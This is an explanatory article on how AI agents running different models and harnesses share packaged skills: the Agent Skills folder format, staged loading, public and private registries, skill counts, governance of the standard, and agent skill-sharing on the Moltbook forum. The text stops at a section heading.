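# How AI agents running different models share skills and workflows

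## Agents, models and packaged skills

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to do work over many steps. It can read files, run commands, search the web and check a result before continuing. Since late 2025, many agents have got some of their know-how from *skills*, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Skills are ordinary text and code files, so agents built on models from different companies can use the same ones. A company can keep one collection of skills, a *skill library*, for all its agents, and strangers can exchange skills on public sites. The agents that share a library are often a *mixed population*, meaning that they differ in model, in the software around the model, or in the work they do.

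The *model* is the trained neural network, such as Claude or GPT, that produces an agent's text and decisions. By itself it cannot open a file or keep notes from one session to the next. The *harness* is the program around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and permissions. An *agent* is a model running in a harness and acting over many steps towards a goal. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. For example, Claude Code is a harness and Claude is the model inside it (*What makes a harness a harness*, 2026, citing Anthropic's documentation).

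At its simplest, a harness is a loop. It sends the model a prompt, the model answers with an action such as a command to run, and the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and repeats until the task is done. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, does this with one tool and about 100 lines of Python. Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and a plug-in market. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi divide the harness into eight components in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). Skills belong to the component they call operational knowledge, the lasting instructions and procedures that shape an agent's behaviour. They exclude the model's weights and the environment the agent works on from the harness. They also concede that the boundary is not always sharp, because developers now train models together with particular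 harnesses.

### Three ways in which agents differ

Two agents may run different *models*. They then receive the same instructions and may read them differently.

Agents may run the same model in different *harnesses*, and the harness can affect how well they perform. Gertler and colleagues cite a programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5, by now an old model, scored 2% in the harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. The benchmark had only 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in OpenCode and six in Cursor, and nobody equalised the computing effort. A more reliable comparison in the same paper used 169 programming tasks and the same model throughout, and when only a package of harness settings was changed, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72.

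Agents may also differ in *specialisation*, the instructions, tools, permissions and skills that fit an agent for one kind of work. Developers once expected to build a separate agent for each field. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes how the company dropped that approach and instead uses one general agent with skills for each field. An agent's specialisation then depends partly on which skill folders it can access. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that connects agents to chat services. According to its *Skills* page, each agent has a workspace whose skills only it can use, and every agent on the machine can use the skills in a shared folder.

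People often change models and harnesses at the same time. Someone who switches from Claude to an OpenAI model, for example, often also switches from Claude Code to OpenAI's harness, Codex, so a change in results could come from the new model or the new harness.

### From Voyager to an open format

Researchers were building skill libraries before skills had a common format. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Voyager, a 2023 research agent that played Minecraft. Voyager's skills were small programs that it made from successful attempts, stored for its own use, and retrieved for later tasks.

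Anthropic's version, released in October 2025, centres on written instructions. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens a skill to an onboarding guide for a new employee. On 18 December the company published the format as an open standard under the name Agent Skills. Within hours, the programmer Willison (2025) found that the standard's homepage listed Cursor, GitHub, VS Code and several other products as adopters, but not OpenAI. Two days later OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation. By July 2026, nine of the eleven harnesses in the study by Barbaste and colleagues could load skills.

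### Inside a skill folder

An invented skill for writing up service outages shows the parts:

```
incident-report/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── timeline.py
├── references/
│   ├── severity.md
│   └── impact.md
└── assets/
    └── template.md
```

Only `SKILL.md` is compulsory. It opens with a short header in YAML, a plain format for labelled data, and continues with instructions in ordinary formatted text:

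```
---
name: incident-report
description: Writes a report on a service outage from its logs. Use when the user asks for an incident report, outage summary or post-mortem.
compatibility: Requires python3
---
1. Run scripts/timeline.py on the log to put events in order of time.
2. Choose a severity level from references/severity.md.
3. Count the affected customers as references/impact.md describes.
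   If a data-analysis agent is available, give it this step.
4. Fill in assets/template.md. Mark each cause as confirmed or suspected.
```

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two header fields. The `name` must consist of 1 to 64 lowercase letters, digits or hyphens and match the folder's name. It cannot begin or end with a hyphen or contain two in a row. The `description` can have up to 1,024 characters and should say what the skill does and when to use it ("Helps with PDFs" is the official example of a poor one). Four more fields are optional: a licence, a compatibility note of up to 500 characters, free-form metadata, and `allowed-tools`, an experimental list of tools the agent may use without asking. The instructions below the header can take any form.

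By convention, the `scripts/` subfolder holds code for the agent to run, `references/` holds documents for it to read, and `assets/` holds material to use in the output, such as templates, images or lookup tables.

Real skills follow this format fairly well. Cao and colleagues collected 11,497 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces in June 2026 and found a header in 97.8% of them. The average `SKILL.md` had 2,078 tokens, the pieces of text that models process. About 60% contained a step-by-step procedure, and only half gave an example. For skills that break the rules, Agent Skills' guide for harness developers, *adding skills support*, recommends leniency, such as loading a skill with an overlong name and logging a warning. But it recommends skipping a skill with no description, because the model would have no basis for choosing it.

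Harness makers have added to the format in ways that affect sharing. Claude Code accepts extra header fields, such as ones that pick the model for a skill or remove tools while the skill is active. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* lists the standard's six fields as the only ones that work outside Claude Code, and uploading a skill with any other header field to Anthropic's own claude.ai fails with an error. Codex keeps its additions in a separate file, `agents/openai.yaml`, instead of changing `SKILL.md`, which makes the skill folder easier to move to another harness.

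### Loading a skill in stages

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and everything in the window costs money and can distract from the task. Agent Skills addresses this with *progressive disclosure*, which means loading a skill piece by piece, in three stages.

The first is discovery. When a session starts, the harness searches certain folders for files named exactly `SKILL.md` and gives the model a list of names and descriptions. Each entry uses roughly 50 to 100 tokens. At this point the model has the two-sentence description of `incident-report` but none of its four steps.

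A skill activates when a task matches its description. In most harnesses, the model does this matching without keyword rules, then opens `SKILL.md` with its file-reading tool or a special tool for loading skills. A user can also call the skill by name. Either way, the whole body of the file enters the context window, so the specification recommends keeping it under 5,000 tokens and 500 lines.

In the last stage, execution, the agent follows the instructions and fetches other files only as it needs them. Scripts save the most context here, because the harness can run a script without showing the model its code. In Anthropic's example, a PDF skill includes a script that extracts every field of a form, and only the list of fields has to enter the context window, not the script or the PDF.

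Twenty skills of the average length that Cao and colleagues measured would take up about 41,600 tokens if the harness loaded them all at the start. Loading only their descriptions takes at most 2,000 tokens, and opening one skill adds about 2,100, for a total of about a tenth as many. The advantage shrinks as a session uses more skills, because each skill's text stays in the context window once loaded. Claude Code normally keeps it there for the rest of the session, but when a long conversation fills the window, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Claude Code then restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill used, starting with the most recent, up to 25,000 in all, so older skills can drop out.

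The list of skill descriptions also takes up context. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* puts Codex's limit for the list at about 2% of the context window. In a 200,000-token window, that is 4,000 tokens, enough for about 40 to 80 full entries. If the list is longer, Codex first shortens the descriptions, then omits some skills and warns the user. An omitted skill is effectively unavailable unless someone calls it by name.

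### Neighbouring things

Once loaded, a skill is part of the *prompt*, the text that the model receives. Unlike a typed prompt, it is stored in a named file and loaded only when a task needs it. It has no more force than other instructions. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* calls a rule in a skill, such as "never edit `.env`" (a file that usually holds passwords), "a request, not a guarantee". Enforcing the rule requires a *hook*, a script that the harness runs at a fixed moment whatever the model decides.

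The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers data, ready-made prompts and tools, which are functions the model can call. A server could give an agent access to a company's customer database, but the agent would still need to know which table records failed logins and when to distrust the count. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish tools, which determine what an agent can do, from skills, which supply the know-how for when and how to do it. Claude Code now loads only the names of MCP tools at the start and fetches their full definitions on demand, so older comparisons saying that MCP tools fill up the context window and skills do not are out of date, at least for Claude Code.

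A *plugin* packages extensions, such as skills and settings for MCP servers, so that they can be installed together. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) introduced the Agent Plugins 1.0 format in August 2026. A plugin in this format is a folder with a small manifest file, and it can carry skills, MCP server settings, or both. The common format leaves out hooks and some other extensions because each harness treats them differently.

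A *workflow* is an ordered series of steps. The four steps in the `incident-report` skill form a workflow, and a company could build a longer one by following that skill with another for notifying customers. Some skills, such as a guide to house style, contain no workflow. Anthropic also uses "dynamic workflow" more narrowly to mean a script that Claude writes to run many agents in the background. The script determines what happens next, whereas with a skill the model does.

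Finally, training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers inside the network. Zhou and colleagues contrast the knowledge that training leaves in the weights, which is hard to inspect and goes stale, with knowledge that an agent picks up while working. Skills belong to the second kind. Anyone can read a skill, correct a line, or delete its folder so that it is gone by the next session, all without access to the model's weights. But the model has to reread the skill each session and be capable of following it.

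### Borderline cases

A folder that holds only a script is not a skill, and a harness searching for `SKILL.md` will skip it. Adding a `SKILL.md` with a proper header and a single instruction to run the script makes it one. OpenClaw also allows a command that the user types to go straight to a tool, without the model reading anything. Used that way, the folder is an ordinary command labelled as a skill. The model may still be able to load the same folder in the normal way, so whether it counts as a skill depends on whether the user or the model calls it.

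In Claude Code, a line of `SKILL.md` can contain a command that the harness runs before the model reads the skill. The harness replaces the command with its output, so the instructions already include, for example, the latest code changes. A file like this is still a skill, but it does not transfer well, because the command does not run in claude.ai's chat or through Anthropic's API.

A skill that tells an agent to call another agent is still a set of instructions, which the agents carry out. In Claude Code, the header field `context: fork` makes the skill's text the prompt for a separate agent that has no access to the earlier conversation. Anthropic warns against using it for a skill that consists only of guidelines, since the second agent would have no task to perform. The field is not one of the six portable ones. A skill can instead make the request in plain words, as step 3 of `incident-report`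 does, but this works only in a harness that can start or reach a second agent. Aider, one of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, runs a single agent by design.

MCP servers can also deliver skills, which blurs the distinction between skills and MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how goose, an open-source agent, gets a code-review skill from an MCP server. The model first receives the skill's name and description, then requests the full `SKILL.md` when a user asks for a review.

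### One skill, four agents

Suppose a company puts `incident-report` in its code repository for four agents to use. Agents A and B run the same Claude model, A in Claude Code and B in OpenClaw. Agent C runs an OpenAI model in Codex. Agent D has the same model and harness as A but specialises in data analysis. Its instructions cover statistics, and it has access to the customer database through MCP. B and C also have access to the database but have no data-analysis agent to call on.

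The company needs only one copy of the folder. Codex looks for skills in `.agents/skills` inside the repository, and a newer edition of OpenClaw's *Skills* lists the same location in OpenClaw's search order. Claude Code looks in `.claude/skills`, where the company can place a link to the folder.

After an outage somebody asks A, B and C in turn for a report.

| Agent | Model and harness | Reads | Runs |
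| - | - | - | - |
| A | Claude in Claude Code | `SKILL.md`, `severity.md`, `template.md` | `timeline.py`; hands the customer count to D |
| B | Same Claude model in OpenClaw | All four text files | `timeline.py`; the database query |
| C | OpenAI model in Codex | All four text files | `timeline.py`; the database query |
| D | As A, specialised in data analysis | `impact.md` | The database query |

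A opens `SKILL.md`, runs the script, and receives a timeline without loading the script's code. It reads the severity scale, passes step 3 to D with the location of `impact.md`, and fills in the template when D returns the number. D doesn't receive the rest of the skill. The company could instead have preloaded `incident-report` into D, but D would then start every job with all of `SKILL.md` in its context window, including three steps it doesn't perform.

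B has the same model and the same text but can still fail at step 1, because the line `Requires python3` in the header does not install Python. If the skill's author adds a requirement in OpenClaw's own notation, OpenClaw checks the host machine for Python before it lists the skill. An agent confined to a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code safely) also needs Python inside the sandbox. Without it, B would find the skill on its list and open it, but be unable to run the script.

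If the company has installed many skills, C may get only a shortened description at the start, so the most important words should come first. C then uses the same files as B. Given the same log and the same version of Python, `timeline.py` should produce the same timeline for all three report writers. Their reports may differ at step 4, because each model has to judge whether the evidence makes a cause "confirmed" or merely "suspected", and `SKILL.md` gives no test for telling them apart.

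## Skill collections as common infrastructure

A company that keeps one `incident-report` folder for four agents has a small shared collection. Public collections let strangers share skills in the same way, and some people who study them have begun to call them infrastructure. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), an essay by an engineering teacher at George Washington University, published by the university's open source program office (GW OSPO), argues for this view. It starts with three public skills, one that edits scientific prose, one that keeps physics simulations numerically stable, and one that builds research budgets under Syracuse University's rules. All three are files of the same kind, and any compatible agent can install them.

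Skill collections can be called common infrastructure if many agents depend on the skills, the skills serve many purposes, and someone maintains them. Roads and widely used code libraries meet all three conditions. Most of the evidence on skill collections comes from registries, and it is easy to misread without knowing how a skill gets into one.

### How a registry works

A *registry* is a service that lists skills so that people or agents can find and install them. One of the best documented is skills.sh, run by the web-hosting company Vercel. It grew out of an installer. Harnesses look for skills in different folders, and Vercel's Andrew Qu had been pasting nearly identical installation instructions for Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and more than ten other agents, according to Vercel's *skills night 69000 ways agents are getting smarter*. The installer replaced them with one command, `npx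 skills add`, followed by the name of a code repository. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced it on 17 January 2026 as the "npm" of AI skills, after the JavaScript package manager, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *狂揽2.4万星标* (2026).

Authors publish a skill on skills.sh by putting its folder in a public GitHub repository, without uploading anything to the site. The installer sends Vercel an anonymous record of each install, and the site uses these records to find new skills and rank them. In January, a reader on the forum Hacker News complained that the top two skills were Vercel's own. Qu replied in the thread, *Show HN*, that people had installed Vercel's skills because the company launched the installer together with one of them. The top skill on the site's front page, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, is still one of the company's own. It is `find-skills`, which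 helps find other skills and has 3.5 million installs.

Installing a skill makes a local copy that the user can change, which Qu describes as deliberate in Anthropic's interview *How Vercel built an ecosystem on the open skills standard*. People who install Anthropic's front-end design skill, for example, often replace its styling advice with advice for the styling tool they prefer. The installer can also update or remove a skill, or fetch one for a single use without keeping a copy. Skill authors no longer need GitHub. Someone at Cloudflare proposed a standard address where any website can list its skills, and Qu added support for it.

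Installs sometimes fail. SkillMaxx, a small commercial site, tries every night to install several hundred add-ons in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Grok Build and Pi. In its *Daily install report 2026-12-01* (2026), 914 of 1,094 attempts succeeded, and 28 of the 180 failures happened only because a key for an outside service was missing. The sample mixes skills with plugins and MCP servers, so the success rate for skills alone could be quite different.

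SkillsMP, another public marketplace, lists each skill with its author, tags, GitHub address and number of stars, which are bookmarks that GitHub users give to a repository. Stars are a worse guide to a skill's popularity than installs because they apply to the whole repository, so a skill in a famous software project looks popular even if nobody has ever loaded it. Most listings do link to a repository that is still accessible. When *SkillFlow* (2025), a study of skill search, processed 43,660 SkillsMP skills, only 91 failed because the repository had disappeared or become inaccessible.

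ClawHub is the OpenClaw ecosystem's skill market, separate from Vercel's. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, responded to Rauch's announcement by saying it would need syncing with ClawHub. The same skill can appear in several of these registries, so adding their totals would count it more than once.

Private registries give an organisation more control. Google Cloud's *Skill Registry overview* describes a skill as an entry that its owner can change, but each revision is a snapshot that nobody can alter afterwards. A company can therefore establish exactly which text an agent was using on a given day, which is hard with editable local copies. Google automatically checks every upload and rejects it if, for example, the archive is over 10 MB, folders are nested more than eight levels deep, or `SKILL.md` has no description. The listed checks cover only the package's form, so a well-formed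 skill with wrong instructions would pass them. Google also supplies a built-in skill that lets agents search the registry and add skills to it.

A registry can be much simpler than this. In Claude Code, it can be a single file, `marketplace.json`, that groups skills into plugins for people to install, as Red Hat's *Building skills for AI agents* explains.

### Block's shared marketplace

Block, the payments company behind Square, has an internal collection of skills that its engineers use with several different agents. Block's *3 principles for designing agent skills* reports over 100 skills, with bundles for roles such as front-end, Android and iOS developers. One skill investigates crashes of the company's restaurant tills. Another contains the on-call routine: which dashboards to check, which logs to pull and how to escalate a problem. Others set up experiments and apply the company's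 style guide for internal interfaces. Much of this knowledge used to be in one person's head or in a document that hardly anyone knew about.

Jones (2026), a vice-president of the Agentic AI Foundation, writes in *Agent Skills: Sharing Team Expertise Across AI Agents* that the collection had grown to hundreds of skills by October 2026. Engineers can use them with their preferred agent, whether Goose, Codex, Claude or Amp. Block can therefore share procedures without making everyone use the same agent, and engineers who change agents can still use the same skills.

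This is good evidence that one collection can supply a mixed population of agents, but weaker evidence that the skills work equally well for all of them, since neither account compares results between agents. Both accounts also come from interested parties, because Block helped set up the foundation that now looks after the skill format.

### Counting public skills

The most quoted figures come from *State of agent skills*, published in October 2026 by Amelia Charles, Andrew Qu and Jonathan Hefner of Vercel. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), a summary of that report by the API directory APIs.io, says that skills.sh reached a million skills in seven months and recorded 280 million installs. GitHub took 27 months to reach a million repositories, and npm took 117 months to reach a million packages. The comparison slightly favours skills, because a skill may be a single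 page of text and can appear on skills.sh without its author doing anything to list it.

Anthropic and the Agentic AI Foundation gave the same totals when the format changed hands that month. Their statements don't independently confirm the totals, because Jones links to Vercel's report for the number of installs and all of the figures describe one registry.

*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) found 3,797,117 files named `SKILL.md` in 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026, about eleven times the roughly 349,000 that GitHub's search estimated. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the study searched one range of file sizes at a time and split any range with more than 1,000 results until it could retrieve them all.

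They then grouped byte-identical files, which left 1,877,981 distinct texts. The other 50.5% of the files were extra copies.

The two totals differ mainly because they count different things. A team that writes a skill for its own project without using Vercel's installer adds a file to GitSkills and nothing to skills.sh. If a hundred public projects install one popular skill and save the folder in their repositories, GitSkills gains a hundred files, while skills.sh still has one listing, with a hundred more installs. But skills.sh includes skills that companies serve from their own websites, which a search of GitHub misses.

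Both figures are probably too low. GitHub's search skips private repositories, inactive ones, most forks (copies of a whole repository) and files over 384 KB, so Destefanis and colleagues call their total a lower bound. Exact matching also misses near-copies, so a copy of the front-end design skill with one paragraph rewritten counts as a distinct text. The share of skills that are largely copied is therefore probably well above half.

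Other researchers got much smaller numbers by searching less widely or filtering more strictly. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) combined GitHub searches, cloned repositories and a registry, then removed exact copies. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) kept only repositories with some public visibility and recent activity. *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) has one of the smallest totals, based on listings collected from skills.sh when the site was a few weeks old.

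| Source | What it counts | Total |
| - | - | - |
| Destefanis and colleagues | `SKILL.md` files in public GitHub repositories, July 2026 | 3,797,117 |
| Destefanis and colleagues | Distinct texts among those files | 1,877,981 |
| Vercel | Skills listed on skills.sh after seven months | 1 million |
| *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* | Distinct files from GitHub and a registry | 138,133 |
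| *How Agent Skills Evolve* | Distinct skills in visible, active repositories | 84,200 |
| Ling and colleagues | Listings on skills.sh, 5 February 2026 | 40,285 |

Growth has been fast but uneven. Ling and colleagues found that skills.sh grew from 2,179 listings to 40,285 in 20 days, with 8,857 added on 25 January. OpenClaw gained many new GitHub stars on the same days, so a burst of publicity probably drove both increases.

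### How many agents depend on shared skills

Vercel's 280 million installs are weaker support for the first premise than they appear, because very few skills account for most of them. The top 375 skills received 62% of installs, an average of roughly 460,000 each. The top 1.2%, about 12,000 skills, received 94%. The other 988,000 averaged about 17 each, and nearly half of all skills have exactly one install.

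A single install may not involve any sharing. Vercel discovers a skill only when someone installs it, and that person may well be the author trying it out. If so, there is no evidence that anyone other than the author installed nearly half of the million skills.

The highest install counts also need some caution. The leaderboard on Vercel's directory has 23 consecutive entries from the website of Feishu, a Chinese office suite. Together they have 16.6 million installs, an average of about 722,000 each, which is almost exactly the count for the first entry. The most likely explanation is that people install the whole set at once, in which case the 16.6 million installs would reflect only about 720,000 decisions. An install also doesn't show that a skill is used. As the previous section explained, a harness can leave a skill off its list when there are too many, and the model may never choose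 it.

Even allowing generously for all this, a few hundred skills are very widely distributed. This concentration is useful because a careful review of 375 skills would cover most of what people install from the registry.

Agents depend on these skills less than a house depends on the power grid, because every installed copy would keep working if skills.sh went offline. The main loss would be a way to find new skills. Agents inside companies can depend on their skills more heavily. Vercel's own data-science agent runs on about 100 skills, covering subjects such as customer metrics and time series, and Qu says that every scenario it handles is now written down as a skill. An agent like that would lose much of its specialisation without its library.

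### The range of purposes

The second premise has better support. The three skills in the GW OSPO essay are hand-picked, but the larger surveys also find a wide range of uses. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* groups the company's internal skills into nine categories. Some of the most popular skills on skills.sh come from non-programmers. Qu mentions a marketer who had never written code before using Claude Code and now has a couple of skills in the site's top 100.

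Software still makes up a large share of the available skills. Ling and colleagues used a language model to sort their 40,285 listings from February by function, and 54.7% fell under software engineering. In Vercel's later report, software engineering accounts for 18% of installs, and its skills average 30% fewer installs than skills overall, which implies about a quarter of listings. Most of the gap comes from how the two sources define the category. Ling and colleagues counted infrastructure work, such as setting up servers, as software engineering, whereas Vercel treats cloud infrastructure separately. Without infrastructure, the February share drops to about 31%, not far from Vercel's.

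The skills people publish do not closely match the ones they install. In February, web-search skills made up 1.4% of listings and averaged 1,268 installs each, while infrastructure skills made up 24% and averaged 114. Ling and colleagues suggest that coding skills are easy to write, so many close substitutes compete for the same users. A search skill needs a reliable connection to an outside service and repairs whenever that service changes, so fewer people make one. However, a few very popular search skills could also produce this gap in averages. Vercel's later report also found more demand than supply in business operations, writing and cloud infrastructure. The cloud infrastructure finding conflicts with the February data, in which infrastructure skills drew fewer installs than average.

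Skills vary less in language than in subject. *What language are agent skills written in?* (Plicara Labs, 2026) found that 85.3% of the distinct texts in GitSkills were in English and 6.2% in Chinese. Among newly written skills, the share in languages other than English rose from 13.0% in the first quarter of 2026 to 16.3% in the second.

Skills can cover many subjects and still add little. *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab*, a critical blog post, argues that many skills repeat published advice that the model already learned in training. Qu partly agrees, and hopes that many current skills will become obsolete. For example, Vercel's guide to React, a toolkit for building web pages, corrects habits that Qu expects future models not to have. A model is much less likely to learn Block's on-call routine in training, because the routine isn't public and may change next month. Skills about one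 organisation's way of working should therefore stay useful for longer than general ones, though most public skills are general. On skills.sh, skills that apply across industries make up 66% of listings and 87.5% of installs.

### Who maintains them

Maintenance is the weakest of the three premises, at least for public skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* found 750,898 commits, or recorded changes, related to its 84,200 skills, an average of about nine per skill. This shows that many people revise what they publish. But the paper selected repositories for recent activity, so the average is weak evidence about the millions of files outside its sample. Even within the sample, many skills may not have changed since they were published.

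Skills also far outnumber the publishers responsible for them. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) used a copy of the skills.sh catalogue that listed 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers, an average of 15 each. Some collections are far larger. The *Land Grab* post describes a developer with more than 200 skills, from engineering to advice for company boards, and one person is unlikely to test all of those whenever something changes.

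Copying makes the problem worse. When an author corrects a mistake, other people get the correction only if they run an update or copy the folder again. Someone who has edited their local version has in effect taken over its maintenance, perhaps without noticing. GitSkills reports 1.9 million surplus copies on GitHub, which suggests how common this could be. Destefanis and colleagues do not assume they know which file in a group of copies was the original.

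The premise is more likely to hold where an organisation has a reason to pay for the work. At BetterFutureLabs, one of the companies Jones describes, engineers update the shared code-review skill when a human reviewer catches a recurring fault it missed, then send everyone the new version. Companies that publish skills for their own products have a similar motive, since a broken skill makes the product look bad. Microsoft's skills for its Azure cloud service and Feishu's for its office suite both rank high on the leaderboard.

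The infrastructure argument holds for a well-maintained internal library such as Block's, and probably for a few hundred popular public skills. It mostly fails for the rest of the million public skills, because many have never had a second user and no one has promised to maintain them.

### A commons with scarce attention

People sometimes describe public skills as a *commons*, a resource that a community shares. The classic example is a village pasture, which too many animals can ruin by overgrazing. Skills can't be overused in this way, because copying a file doesn't use it up, no matter how many agents load it. Economists call such goods non-rival.

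The attention of people looking for a skill does run short. In the February data, 46.3% of listings shared a name with at least one other listing, and a few names appeared more than 100 times. Names are a crude measure of duplication, since two skills called `code-review` may have nothing else in common and two near-identical skills may have different names. Still, anyone searching has to sort through them. Ling and colleagues add that duplicates split installs and feedback, which makes it harder for a good version to stand out. A registry does resemble the pasture in that the person who posts the hundredth copy bears almost none of this burden. The *Land Grab* post describes an extreme case, a library advertised as having over 1,000 skills. Its own folder held about a tenth of that number, and the rest came from other people's collections.

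Some duplication is useful. A project that saves a copy of a skill can keep using it if the author deletes the original, and an edited copy may suit the project better. Ling and colleagues accept that repetition helps when the new version adds something such as stronger safety checks or clearer documentation. The high share of copies in GitSkills is therefore poor evidence of waste by itself.

Competent review is even scarcer. The GW OSPO essay, which calls curation "the scarce good", points out that skills are designed so that users need less expertise than the author. This makes it harder for users to notice a wrong instruction, and the agent's output looks just as tidy when there is one. Install counts can't replace review, because thousands of people may have copied a skill without any of them being able to judge it. Some companies pay people to review skills. At Brainlabs, staff in any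 job can submit a skill through the note-taking software Notion, and a person checks it before it goes out to the company's agents. A public registry that took in thousands of skills a day would need a large staff to do the same.

Sharing improvements takes work too. The George Washington author's scientific-writing skill has more than a hundred forks. Duncan Brown, Syracuse's vice president for research, made one of them for physicists, with advice on treating equations as part of the prose. Brown gave it a version number and, unlike most people who copy skills, recorded what had changed and why in a file called `HISTORY.md`. Anyone can now trace the changes between the two versions and merge the best of both.

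Licences determine whether people may copy a skill. The format's specification and documentation have open licences (Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0 respectively), but these don't cover the skills that people write in the format. Each author chooses a licence separately, and the licence field in the header is optional. If an author grants no licence, ordinary copyright applies, and being able to download a file does not give someone permission to republish it. Copying can also separate a skill from its licence. The header of Anthropic's `web-artifacts-builder` skill, which Destefanis and colleagues reproduce, refers the reader to `LICENSE.txt`, so someone who copies only `SKILL.md` passes on the reference without the licence.

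### Who governs the format

Until October 2026, Anthropic had the final say over changes to the Agent Skills format, although it had published the format as an open standard that anyone could use without permission. The GW OSPO essay pointed this out in August. The Model Context Protocol already belonged to a foundation, where a board and a technical committee worked under published rules. Agent Skills had only a GitHub discussion thread for proposals, with no charter, release schedule or formal role for other companies. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026), a German trade article, notes that the specification had no version number either. A harness maker therefore could not say which version of the standard its product followed.

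Outsiders did have some influence under this arrangement. Cloudflare proposed a way to find skills at a standard web address, and Qu supported it in Vercel's installer while the proposal was still moving through the official process. But their influence depended on Anthropic's goodwill and on one popular tool adopting the idea early.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had set up in December 2025. Simon Willison had predicted the move when the standard first came out. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) lists what was transferred: the name and logo, the GitHub organisation that hosts the specification, and the website agentskills.io. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals, not as delegates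 of their employers. David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag are the lead maintainers. Nobody has to join the foundation to use the format or contribute to it. The foundation took on three other projects the same day, from OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, which brought its total to ten (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

The move addresses the main criticism from August, since a committee drawn from several companies now guides the specification. Anthropic proposed that the maintainers begin with numbered releases, a formal procedure for proposals and security guidance for people who write or install skills, but all three were still plans when the move was announced. The engineers serve as individuals, but they may be less independent in practice than that suggests, because their employers make the products that the decisions affect.

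The foundation controls the specification but not most of what users encounter. Vercel still decides how skills.sh ranks its listings, and Google decides what its registry accepts. Anthropic still keeps its own popular skills in a separate GitHub account under its name. The maintainers could add one of Claude Code's extra header fields to the standard, but they can't make other harnesses support it or stop Anthropic from adding more. More than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format by October, and each platform's developers still decide how it loads skills and what those skills may do. The foundation also can't correct copies that people have already made, so if a widely used skill contains a mistake, its author and everyone who copied it have to fix their own versions.

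## Agents that share skills with other agents

People usually choose which skills an agent has, but an agent that can use the web can also publish a skill, or read about one and install it. Moltbook, a public forum where agents talk to each other, opened in January 2026. Most claims that agents teach one another skills come from studies of that forum.

### Four ways a skill can spread

Suppose `incident-report` appears in a public registry, and a month later a stranger's agent is using it. Several quite different things may have happened.

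| What happened | Evidence that would establish it |
| - | - |
| A person published the skill | The person's own account of it, or a record of a manual upload. A name on the listing isn't enough, because an agent can use its owner's account. |
| A person had an agent publish it | The agent's log, including the instruction to publish |
| An agent published it on its own schedule | The log of a scheduled run in which the agent decided to publish, with no request from a person about that skill |
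| An agent adopted it because another agent recommended it | A log in which the agent reads the recommendation, installs the skill and uses it on a task, plus some reason to think it would not have done so otherwise |

A forum post announcing a new skill looks the same whether the owner dictated it or the agent wrote it unprompted. Even an agent that publishes on a schedule does so because a person set the schedule and gave it an account. Adoption is harder to observe, since it happens on the adopting agent's computer. The last condition in the table also matters, because two agents may install the same weather skill only because both owners asked about the weather.

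### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Nearly all of the evidence involves OpenClaw, which its creator first called Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a new agent begins with "hatching", in which it asks its owner a prepared series of questions. After that, a few text files determine much of what it does. *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists the main ones as `SOUL.md`, `HEARTBEAT.md` and `MEMORY.md`, which together cover personality, beliefs, posting rules and what the agent carries over between sessions.

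The *heartbeat* wakes an agent at set intervals, so the agent can browse a site, write a post or continue a job without anyone sending it a message.

OpenClaw grew very quickly and has since slowed. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 2,151 changes to its code in December 2025, 16,832 in May 2026 and 7,124 in June. Its registry, ClawHub, nearly doubled in size between March and June, to 65,175 skills.

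Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with communities called submolts, but its rules let only agents post, comment and vote. Li (2026) explains in *The Moltbook Illusion* that agents take part by following Moltbook's own `SKILL.md`, which sets how often they check the site and suggests things to post. The forum therefore depends on a shared skill, though the site supplies it and owners choose to give it to their agents.

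Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. The site is still running but is much quieter than at its launch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed it until 6 October and found that the number of agents active each week had peaked near 124,000 and then fallen to less than a tenth of that. Agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day. Over the whole period, 184,909 agents posted or commented at least once. The much larger totals in news stories count registrations. When the site had 1.5 million registered agents, about 17,000 people controlled them all.

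Moltbook's agents run a mix of Claude, GPT, Gemini and open models, mostly in the same harness. Much of the research covers the forum's first few weeks, when the agents ran older models than those now in use.

### What agents post about skills

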